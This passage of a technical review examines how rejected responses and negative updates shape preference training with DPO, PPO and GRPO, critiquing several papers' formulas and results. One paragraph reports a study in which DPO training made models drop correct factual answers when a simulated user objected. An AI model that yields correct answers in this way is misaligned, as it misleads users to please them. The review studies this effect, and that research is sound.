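Suppose the model being trained answers a question correctly 80% of the time, while the chosen responses are correct 60% of the time and the rejected ones 40%. Imitating the chosen responses would lower the model's accuracy towards 60%. The formula with $\beta=1$ instead multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $(0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6)=2.25$, from 4 to 9, which raises accuracy to 90%. The chosen responses therefore do not always limit how good the model can become. Pan and colleagues infer such a limit from the formula, and it holds in the case they give, where $\beta=1$ and the reference model writes the rejected responses.

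Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple linear classifier that learns from two teachers. The useful part of the signal is $(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$, where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student match the correct classifier. It is positive whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, even if the student is better than both teachers. It shrinks as the student improves, so the teachers' errors matter more. In high dimensions those errors rarely align with the student's own, but a student trained for too long still fits them.

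The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 possible combinations and used GPT-4o to score the models' answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the gap between the paired models' average scores until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. If most of Pan and colleagues' pairs were already past that point, making the rejected response worse would have changed little. Both studies also found that poor chosen responses limit the gain. When the chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is far weaker than the trained model, the average rose by only 2.1 points.

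Once the chosen responses were as good as the model's own, Geng and colleagues found little further benefit from better ones, whereas Pan and colleagues' win rate kept rising up to the best tier. The choice of tests explains part of this disagreement. Tests with checkable answers make up most of Geng and colleagues' average, and on two such tests, GSM8K and IFEval, Pan and colleagues' scores rose by only about one point each over the whole range of chosen responses. Strong chosen responses seem to matter most for the style and substance of open-ended answers, which a model can learn by imitation.

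*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using better models to write the preference data brought no improvement over the older dataset, but increasing the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses did. According to Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the final data contained 125,000 pairs with Qwen3-32B's answer preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

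A rejected response can also be too good. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, Tülu-3-8B-SFT got worse when DPO trained it to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32-billion or 14-billion one. Both responses in each pair were far better than what Tülu would write, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

### What else the model learns from the contrast

The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ in the formula reflects every difference between the two sources, including differences unrelated to quality. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 of them per response. When they trained it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training it to imitate the three-heading responses instead reduced the number to 4.4. The result is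 evidence, as they argue, that a model can go beyond its training examples, but it would be a serious failure if nobody had wanted more headings.

The risk is greatest when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a single irrelevant feature can then identify the chosen response. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of one model's answers and $p_r$ of the other's, the accuracy is

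$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

When bullet points appear in 90% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones, a rule that checks only for bullet points is right 80% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't make the rule less accurate. In one dataset, a simple classifier given only formatting features perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems.

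Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on such data. Its average over four tests fell by 0.14 points, whereas training on the original dataset, which used many models and a judge, raised it by 4.80. Drawing from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four other models they tried. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who gained 5 points on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from a single pair of Qwen models, though the trained models, generators and amounts of data all differ. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search agent's responses over those of the 3-billion-parameter version lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

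Some of the unwanted lessons affect accuracy directly. Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 factual questions that they could all answer correctly, then had a simulated user object to each answer. The Olmo 3 model abandoned its correct answer about 12% of the time before DPO, 35% after training on pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, and 0.6% after training with the labels reversed. Qwen3-32B gives way much more readily than Qwen3-0.6B, and Olmo 3 shifted towards the preferred model's behaviour even though almost none of the training examples show a user objecting. Imitating the chosen responses in the full Olmo 3 dataset produced less than half of DPO's increase in abandoned answers, so the comparison with the rejected responses accounts for most of this harm, as it does for the gains from weak data.

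Even on mathematics, the benefit of the contrast may not depend on one answer being right and the other wrong. *Decomposing the Delta*, a 2026 paper, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The larger model's score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions, including the one that preferred incorrect solutions over correct ones. Some of these small improvements may be noise, but the results give little support to the idea that a rejected response helps mainly by showing the model a wrong answer.

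### Endpoint probing

Comparing finished models shows how much the rejected responses contributed overall, but not when during training they contributed. To find out when, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed endpoint probing in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They train a model to the end and record its answers, called endpoints, to a set of held-out prompts. They then return to checkpoints saved earlier in training and calculate whether the next update would make the endpoints more or less likely.

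The calculation takes the inner product of two gradients, that of the training loss and that of the endpoint loss, which is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the endpoints. A positive score means that the update moves the model towards its final answers. Gradients add up, so the score splits exactly into one part for each half of the DPO loss. For a single pair and a single endpoint whose log-probability has gradient $s_e$, the two parts are

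$$\delta_+=d_w\,(s_e\cdot s_w),\qquad \delta_-=-\,d_l\,(s_e\cdot s_l)$$

The negative half moves the model towards an endpoint when lowering the probability of the rejected response makes that endpoint more likely. The score is a linear approximation, but it matched the measured effect of a single gradient step almost perfectly.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback with DPO. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the positive half accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the negative half had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative half counteracted this movement. Later in training, the two effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same reversal.

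In the late phase of training, raising the likelihood of the chosen responses makes the model's final answers less likely. This would fit the measurements of likelihood displacement if the policy had by then moved towards text that resembled neither the chosen nor the rejected response.

Either half of the loss can have a negative score without being harmful, since the final answers aren't necessarily the best ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the negative half during the early phase and, in a separate run, the positive half during the late phase. Win rates fell in both runs. The researchers conclude that each half usefully restrains the other when it works against the final answers.

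### Changing the balance during training

Controlled DPO (cDPO) gradually shifts weight from the positive half to the negative half during training. It multiplies the positive half by $2(1-\lambda_t)$ and the negative half by $2\lambda_t$, where $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of AlpacaEval comparisons each model won against its own starting point.

| | DPO | cDPO, range over several schedules |
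|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.1% | 83.6–87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 69.5–77.5% |

These gains are large and don't depend on picking the best schedule. But the win rates are not corrected for length, and a phase of training with only the negative half could easily change response length.

The schedules also fit poorly with the explanation behind them. For Qwen3-1.7B, the selected schedule omits the negative half for the first 100 steps, although removing it during the first 120 steps had lowered the win rate. The two results are compatible because the earlier test measured the win rate during that phase, while cDPO goes on to train with the negative half. Omitting the negative half early evidently does no lasting damage, so its role as a brake may not matter much for the finished model.

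The gain may simply come from fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Training on the positive half alone is a weighted form of this fine-tuning, which many developers do before DPO anyway, but Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on a different dataset. A run that fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's chosen responses and then used ordinary DPO would show how much of the gain comes from the schedule.

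Wang and colleagues found a different pattern in reinforcement learning with PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. Throughout training, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers and the negative half moved it away, and the two nearly cancelled. They suggest that the negative half keeps the model exploring alternatives. On-policy data alone doesn't explain the difference from DPO, because DPO trained on fresh samples showed the same reversal as ordinary DPO.

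The scheduled versions of PPO and GRPO also beat the standard ones in every setting, but some of the schedules change very little. The one selected for GRPO on a function-calling task weakens the negative half by at most 0.1%, and the one for PPO on Qwen3-1.7B weakens it by at most 1%. The gains in these two cases are more likely due to chance than to such small adjustments.

### Which rejected responses help most

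Where a rejected response comes from may matter more than how bad it is. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their rejected responses with ones sampled from the model itself, the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Changing the quality of all the rejected responses had moved the win rate by less than three points. When the chosen responses were poor, the same replacement added only 1.9 points.

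Sampling alone isn't enough, though. Pan and colleagues also considered a version of DPO that keeps the chosen responses fixed and draws every rejected response from the current policy, without judging it. When $\beta$ is small, all pairs have nearly the same weight, and the average push on the rejected responses is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

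Pushing down every response in proportion to how often the model writes it has no effect on average, because the probabilities always sum to one. The model then mostly imitates the chosen responses. In one experiment, this version scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval, and plain imitation scored 35.8%. A rejected response from the model itself is useful only if something singles it out from the model's other responses. A judge can do this. DPO with Penalization uses greedy decoding instead, which always picks the model's default answer, whether or not that answer is bad.

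Pan and colleagues' formula also shows what an ideal set of rejected responses would look like. To reach a target policy $\pi^*$, the data must satisfy $\pi_w/\pi_l\propto(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\beta}$. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) also arrives at a power-law condition with exponent $\beta$, and proves that when preference data meet it, DPO's log-ratio reward is the only form of reward that recovers the target. If the reference model writes the chosen responses, the ideal source of rejected ones is

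$$\pi_l\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi^*}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, making a fault ten times rarer requires it to appear only about 1.26 times as often in the rejected responses as in the chosen ones. In theory, the best rejected responses are therefore typical outputs of the model, with its faults slightly overrepresented. In real preference pairs, the rejected and chosen responses differ far more than this, which would make the exact optimum extreme. Developers avoid it by stopping training long before they reach it.

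*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) gives a procedure for finding hard negatives, meaning bad responses that the model rates highly. The method, MC-PO, collects several candidates and draws one as the rejected response with probability

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_\theta(x,y_j)}}$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward implied by the current policy. If three candidates have values of $\beta r_\theta$ of 2, 1 and 0, MC-PO picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The candidates that the model overrates most get most of the training. However, a candidate may have a high reward because it is good, and the weights cannot distinguish that from an error.

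Another option is to use several rejected responses at once. Writing $r_w$ and $r_i$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the chosen response and of $K$ rejected ones, the usual extension of DPO is

$$-\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{r_i}}$$

With $K=1$ this is the DPO loss. The push on each rejected response is proportional to its share of the sum in the denominator, so this loss also concentrates on the ones that the model rates highest. Adding rejected responses makes the total downward push stronger and longer-lasting. At the start of training, the push is $K/(K+1)$, which is 0.5 with one rejected response and 0.91 with ten. With ten rejected responses and $\beta=0.1$, the margin has to grow by another 23 log units before the push fades to the level it would have with one. A developer who adds rejected responses without raising $\beta$ or shortening training may therefore see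 more of the damage that DPO already does.

Wrong answers can be very informative when they are plausible. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and another on incorrect ones, then chose the option with the highest ratio of the first model's probability to the second's. During a critical phase of training, the incorrect answers raised accuracy much more than the correct ones. But this method only ranks given options. Because it doesn't generate answers, it avoids the problem of which other outputs become more likely when a bad answer becomes less likely.

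### Which tokens deserve the push

Most of a rejected response may be good. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can contain correct formulas and arithmetic, but DPO pushes the model away from the whole response. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives each rejected token its own weight to avoid this.

They compute the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability and take its inner product with two others, the gradient of the chosen response and the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two products is the token's score $s_t$. A high score means that pushing the token down would also push down text the model should learn, which is gradient entanglement measured one token at a time. The weight is

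$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

and it multiplies the token's log-ratio in the DPO loss. The weights depend on context. In one example, a code-block marker received a high weight because the prompt had forbidden any extra text, while in another, where the prompt contained no such rule, the same marker received a low one. Calculating the weights for 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run.

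GAW-PO's token weights can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, because the fraction inside the formula lies between −1 and 1. Dutulescu and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that tokens in conflict with the chosen response get weights close to 1. The average weight was 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the total push on rejected responses as well as redistributing it.

The comparison of GAW-PO with DPO used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and averaged its scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge. With $\beta=0.1$, GAW-PO scored 41.99 and DPO 41.02, but GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high. A fairer comparison used the same learning rate for both and varied $\beta$. DPO did best at about 0.02, and its score collapsed when $\beta$ was much smaller. GAW-PO kept improving down to 0.002, the smallest value tested, where it scored higher than DPO at any setting.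 Two control runs at $\beta=0.002$ replaced GAW-PO's calculated weights.

| Weights on rejected tokens, $\beta=0.002$ | Average | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

DPO lost almost all of its performance at this value of $\beta$, and halving the push on every token prevented that collapse. Mouiche and Bahi's experiments had not shown whether a uniform reduction would be enough. Here it provided most of the benefit, and choosing the tokens by their gradients added another 2.09 points.

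More than half of that gain comes from HumanEval+. Without it, the advantage over uniform weights is about one point, mostly from the other coding tests, reasoning and general knowledge. Mathematics scores hardly differed, although one motivation for the method is that wrong solutions can contain correct intermediate steps. The HumanEval+ result is also sensitive to how the method averages gradients. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the dataset's average gradient with two cluster averages, the score on that test was 63.01, about the same as with uniform weights. With four or eight clusters, it returned to about 75.6.

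There is moderate evidence that some rejected tokens should be pushed down less than others, and much better evidence that DPO's total push is too strong at small $\beta$. In Sun's method, weighting tokens this way could reduce the push on the parts of the greedy response that agree with the chosen one.

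## Negative updates in RLHF compared with offline losses

RLHF also pushes the model away from bad responses, although its objective has no term for rejected ones. Reinforcement-learning algorithms do this by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets, from each response's reward. The difference is the response's advantage. If the advantage is negative, the response scored worse than usual, and training makes it less likely.

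### One group of four responses

PPO takes its baseline from a second network, which predicts the final reward from each point in the text, so the advantage can differ from token to token. GRPO has no such network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. Suppose the model writes four solutions to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The first row of the table shows the resulting advantages.

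| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 9, 8, 8, 7 (from a reward model) | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

The upward and downward pushes balance within each group, and a group with equal rewards provides no learning signal. The softmax multiplies each push by one minus the token's probability, so in the first group, a token in a wrong solution gets a push of −0.12 on its logit if its probability is 0.8, and −0.52 if its probability is 0.1.

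The response that scored 7 in the last row would have had a positive advantage among weaker responses. With a reward model, a negative update therefore means only that a response was worse than the policy's usual answer. When a program checks the answer, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a wrong solution never gets a positive advantage.

### Fresh samples and stored ones

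DPO lowers the probability of the same rejected responses on every pass through the data, while PPO and GRPO push down only responses the policy has just generated. If a type of mistake falls from 10% of the policy's responses to 1%, PPO and GRPO push against it a tenth as often, with no need for a gate, a floor or a change in the loss.

Sampling also partly protects against the squeezing effect. The policy will almost never generate a stored response to which it assigns extremely low probability, so training will almost never push that response down. But any long response contains a few unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.01 is sampled about once in every hundred times the policy reaches that point in the text, and if the response fails, training pushes the token's logit down by almost the maximum amount. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which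 analyses GRPO in models that call search tools, identifies two main sources of damage to correct responses: wrong responses with low probability, and similarity between wrong and correct responses.

PPO and GRPO also limit each step by clipping. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. For a negative advantage $A$, the objective contains $A\max(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon)$, so the push on the token stops once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. With the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$, training can lower a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 before it needs new samples.

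This limit still allows large changes to a whole response. If the probability of every token in a 200-token response fell by 20%, the response's log-probability would drop by about 45. Clipping also has no effect when the trainer makes only one update per batch, because $\rho$ is then always 1. Sampling probably limits the negative updates more than clipping does.

### Training on wrong answers only

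In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how much negative updates achieve alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, sampling eight solutions per problem and giving each a reward of +1 if correct or −1 if wrong. One run used only the wrong solutions and another only the correct ones. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition problems.

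| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@16 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

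Training on wrong solutions alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO's 13.1. It also kept the original model's pass@256, while training on correct solutions alone lowered it by almost six points. The pass@256 differences on AIME are less impressive, since 53.3% against 46.7% means 16 problems solved against 14. On Qwen3-4B, training on wrong solutions alone reached a pass@1 of 94.0% on MATH, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, while training on correct solutions alone made the model worse.

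Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the gradient of the softmax. Pushing down a wrong token raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability, so the freed probability goes to alternatives that were already likely. Tokens with a probability near 1, such as those for routine grammar, hardly change in probability. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

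The first part of this explanation uses the same formula as Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, which they describe as a danger. Both descriptions can be right, because squeezing does the most harm when training pushes down unlikely tokens, and wrong solutions the policy has just written consist mostly of likely tokens.

The gap between the positive-only and negative-only runs is still puzzling. A response is either correct or wrong, so the two probabilities sum to one and

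$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{correct})=-\nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong})$$

Making correct answers more common is the same objective as making wrong answers rarer. With unlimited samples and one plain gradient step per batch, the two runs would have been identical, apart from the effects of averaging over response length. The difference must come from how real training departs from these conditions, such as by sampling only eight responses per problem and making several updates on each batch.

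A problem that the model always solves shows how this could happen. Suppose the model uses each of two valid methods half the time. Positive-only training raises the probability of whichever method it happens to sample more often, so that method is sampled even more, and it can come to dominate by chance. Negative-only training makes no update on this problem because there are no wrong solutions to penalise. On harder problems, the same drift could eliminate a method that the model needs on some of its 256 attempts.

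The identity holds only for responses sampled from the current policy, so it gives little support to stronger negative terms in offline losses. Applying the same constant downward push to stored text is gradient ascent, which made Zhang and colleagues' unlearned models produce gibberish. Even with fresh samples, Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after several hundred updates on wrong solutions alone. Including correct solutions at a tenth of their normal weight prevented the decline. They also tested mainly Qwen models, which already reason well about mathematics. In Abdolmaleki and colleagues' experiment on Gemma, training on bad responses alone worked only with a strong KL term.

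*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) defines a version of GRPO that keeps only the updates with negative advantages. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' version, it ignores problems on which every attempt failed, because all the advantages there are zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) proposes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, then using these solutions as negative samples.

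### When negative updates lower correct answers too

Fresh samples don't remove gradient entanglement. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured it in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight solutions, made a single GRPO update, recorded how much the log-probability of the correct solutions changed, and reset the model. They repeated the measurement with the negative advantages set to zero.

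In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with ordinary GRPO, the correct solutions to a substantial share of questions gained very little probability, and some became less likely. Without the negative updates, many of the same solutions gained several times as much. Deng and colleagues call this problem lazy likelihood displacement, a milder form of the displacement in DPO.

The wrong solutions to the affected questions were often nearly right. One had the correct answer in the wrong format. Another correctly listed the primes below 30 but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it left 29 out of the overlap. GRPO penalises every token in such a solution equally, including the steps it shares with correct solutions.

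GRPO's weighting probably makes this worse. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each wrong solution has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of eight, that is −0.38 when one solution is correct and −2.65 when seven are. Each wrong solution is therefore penalised most on problems the model nearly always solves, where a failure is especially likely to be a small slip in otherwise good work.

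Deng and colleagues prove that a correct solution gains less when its hidden states resemble those of the wrong solutions, much as in Razin and colleagues' CHES score for DPO. Deng and colleagues' remedy, NTHR, computes this similarity for each token of a wrong solution and reduces the penalty on the most similar tokens. In the single-update test, NTHR increased the gains of the correct solutions on every question, and by much more than reducing the penalty on the same number of random tokens did.

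The effect on accuracy is less clear. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests, with one greedy answer per problem.

| Model | Before | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

NTHR scores higher every time, but two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the whole gain comes from six more correct answers on those two tests, while scores on the larger MATH500 and Olympiad tests fell.

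Removing all the negative updates isn't a good solution either. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it lowered the average score from 41.1 to 39.8, although about half of that drop comes from a single AIME problem. Wang and colleagues' probing also suggested that negative updates are useful in PPO and GRPO, even though they move the model away from its final answers.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO on the same prompts

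Early comparisons of RLHF with DPO mostly compared training on fresh samples with training on stored pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates the risk of stored pairs with an example of three possible responses, the third of which the reference model never gives. For a pair that prefers the first response to the second, giving the second zero probability minimises the DPO loss. DPO may then give the first a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9. PPO can't end there, because the third response would make its KL penalty infinite.

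*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) suggests that fresh sampling and negative gradients both make training mode-seeking, meaning the policy can concentrate on some good responses instead of covering everything in the data. On this view, an offline loss with a negative gradient already has one of RLHF's two advantages.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also ran DPO on new samples to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of fresh data. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained separate models for mathematics, with a program checking the answers, and for chat, with a reward model. Within each task, DPO and GRPO used the same prompts and source of reward. The stored pairs were also the starting model's own responses, so they differed from the fresh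 ones mainly in being generated earlier.

| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, stored pairs | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

GRPO beats ordinary DPO on every test, by 4.4 points in mathematics and by 16 to 22 in chat. But DPO on fresh samples closes the gap in mathematics, overtakes GRPO on AlpacaEval and recovers about three quarters of the difference on Arena-Hard. Most of what looked like an advantage of reinforcement learning was an advantage of up-to-date samples. (The chat gains had a price. Fresh-sample DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.)

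When Lanchantin and colleagues trained with DPO on fresh mathematics samples, they also tried adding a likelihood term for the chosen response. It didn't help, which they attribute to the chosen responses losing little probability without it. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' findings, since the average probability can hold steady while correct answers to some questions become less likely. Lanchantin and colleagues' result suggests that stale pairs cause much of the severe displacement in offline DPO.

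GRPO also tends to do well in other direct comparisons, but the ranking of methods varies. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to reason before answering chat requests, using the same prompts and reward model for PPO, GRPO, and DPO on fresh pairs. GRPO gave the best results overall. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 58.0% of GSM8K problems after GRPO and 49.1% after offline DPO. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO was slightly ahead, at 34.0% against 32.5%. On the harder MATH problems, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of each other.

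*Align2Speak* (2025) applied GRPO to a speech-synthesis model and compared it with offline DPO on the same prompts. GRPO had the lower character error rate, 0.56 against 0.89, though the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. Like the GSM8K result, this comparison changes both the loss and the freshness of the samples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF?

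The derivation of DPO promises the same optimum as RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this depends on a hidden assumption, that the policy which is optimal for RLHF gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Let $m$ be the plain margin and $\Delta r$ the true reward gap between the two responses. The optimal policy for RLHF has the margin

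$$m^*=m_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

If the reference model's margin $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is negative enough, the KL penalty outweighs the reward and $m^*$ is negative too. With $\Delta r=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and a reference margin of −15, $m^*$ is −5, so the optimal policy under the RLHF objective still gives the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the chosen one.

DPO's loss can fall while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. HyPO is meant to correct this premature satisfaction. In the example, DPO's weight on the pair has dropped to 36% of its initial value by the time the margin reaches zero. With a reference margin of −47, it would have dropped to 2%, and the pair could easily stay misranked.

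Yang and colleagues found that the assumption failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and $\beta=0.1$. But the test mostly counted pairs with a negative reference margin, because the reference margins had a standard deviation of 47 and the average reward correction $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.2. As with Sun's gate, a negative margin may only mean that the chosen response is longer. Both responses may also be so improbable that their order hardly affects what the model writes.

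DPO and RLHF can be equivalent without this assumption, contrary to the claim that their equivalence depends on it. Suppose annotators judge the same pair many times and disagree as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The expected DPO loss is then lowest when $\beta(m-m_{\mathrm{ref}})=\Delta r$, which is also RLHF's optimum, whether or not $m^*$ is positive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO works for either sign of $m^*$.

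The proof that equivalence fails raises the margin of one pair slightly above $m^*$ and shows that the DPO loss falls. But this step also works when the assumption holds. It only requires that the pair always has the same label, because the DPO loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, while RLHF's optimum stays at $m^*$. So the two methods differ because pairs in real datasets are usually labelled only once, even without a bad reference model. If RLHF's optimum favours the rejected response, an optimiser that goes past it may even match the annotators' preferences better.

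The practical warning about bad reference models survives this objection. As a correction, Yang and colleagues add a reward for the plain margin to the RLHF objective and derive a new loss, Constrained Preference Optimization. (They abbreviate it CPO, but it is unrelated to the earlier CPO with a likelihood term.) With $\tilde m$ again the margin relative to the reference model, the loss on a pair is

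$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\tilde m-\gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The new part requires a larger margin before the push fades. It strengthens the pushes on both responses equally, so it isn't a separate negative-sample term. As written, the formula can't work as intended on long responses. For example, a 200-token response with a probability of $4\times10^{-20}$ makes the required margin so large that the push would never fade. The code presumably rescales these probabilities.

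With the ordinary reference model, the new loss scored 26.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. These baselines are suspiciously weak, since Meng and colleagues reported about 40% for DPO and 45% for SimPO with the same starting model. The gains were larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used 20% of the data for this fine-tuning, DPO scored 17.2% and the new loss scored 27.6%.

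The paper also tests a version of DPO that replaces negative reference margins with zero, which is HyPO's rule. This version scored 23.9%, ten points below the new loss under the same judge. That result is hard to reconcile with the large gains reported for HyPO. The main benchmark comparison includes no PPO or GRPO run, so it can't show whether the correction brings DPO closer to RLHF in practice.

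### DPO with a negative-sample term against RLHF

None of these studies compares DPO plus a penalty on a third response with RLHF on the same data. Sun's baselines were all offline losses. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* covers 20 DPO variants, counting DPO itself, but describes none of them as penalising a third response. No variant beat plain DPO significantly over five runs each, although the statistical test was so strict that even a four-point gain wasn't significant. KTO, the method closest to having a separate negative term, scored 51.2% on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, between DPO's 49.1% and GRPO's 58.0%.

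Lanchantin and colleagues added the GRPO loss, with its negative updates on wrong solutions, to a version of DPO that compares every correct solution with every wrong one. On mathematics problems, training with the combined loss gave about the same reward as training with DPO alone on fresh samples. An extra push against bad responses may therefore add little when the pairs are already up to date.

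Sun's stored greedy responses are stale samples too. Regenerating them every ten steps would show whether the penalty works better on the current policy's responses. A fair comparison with RLHF would also need a DPO run on fresh pairs without the penalty. Otherwise, an improvement over offline DPO could come from information that fresh pairs would supply even without the penalty.

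## Effects on diversity

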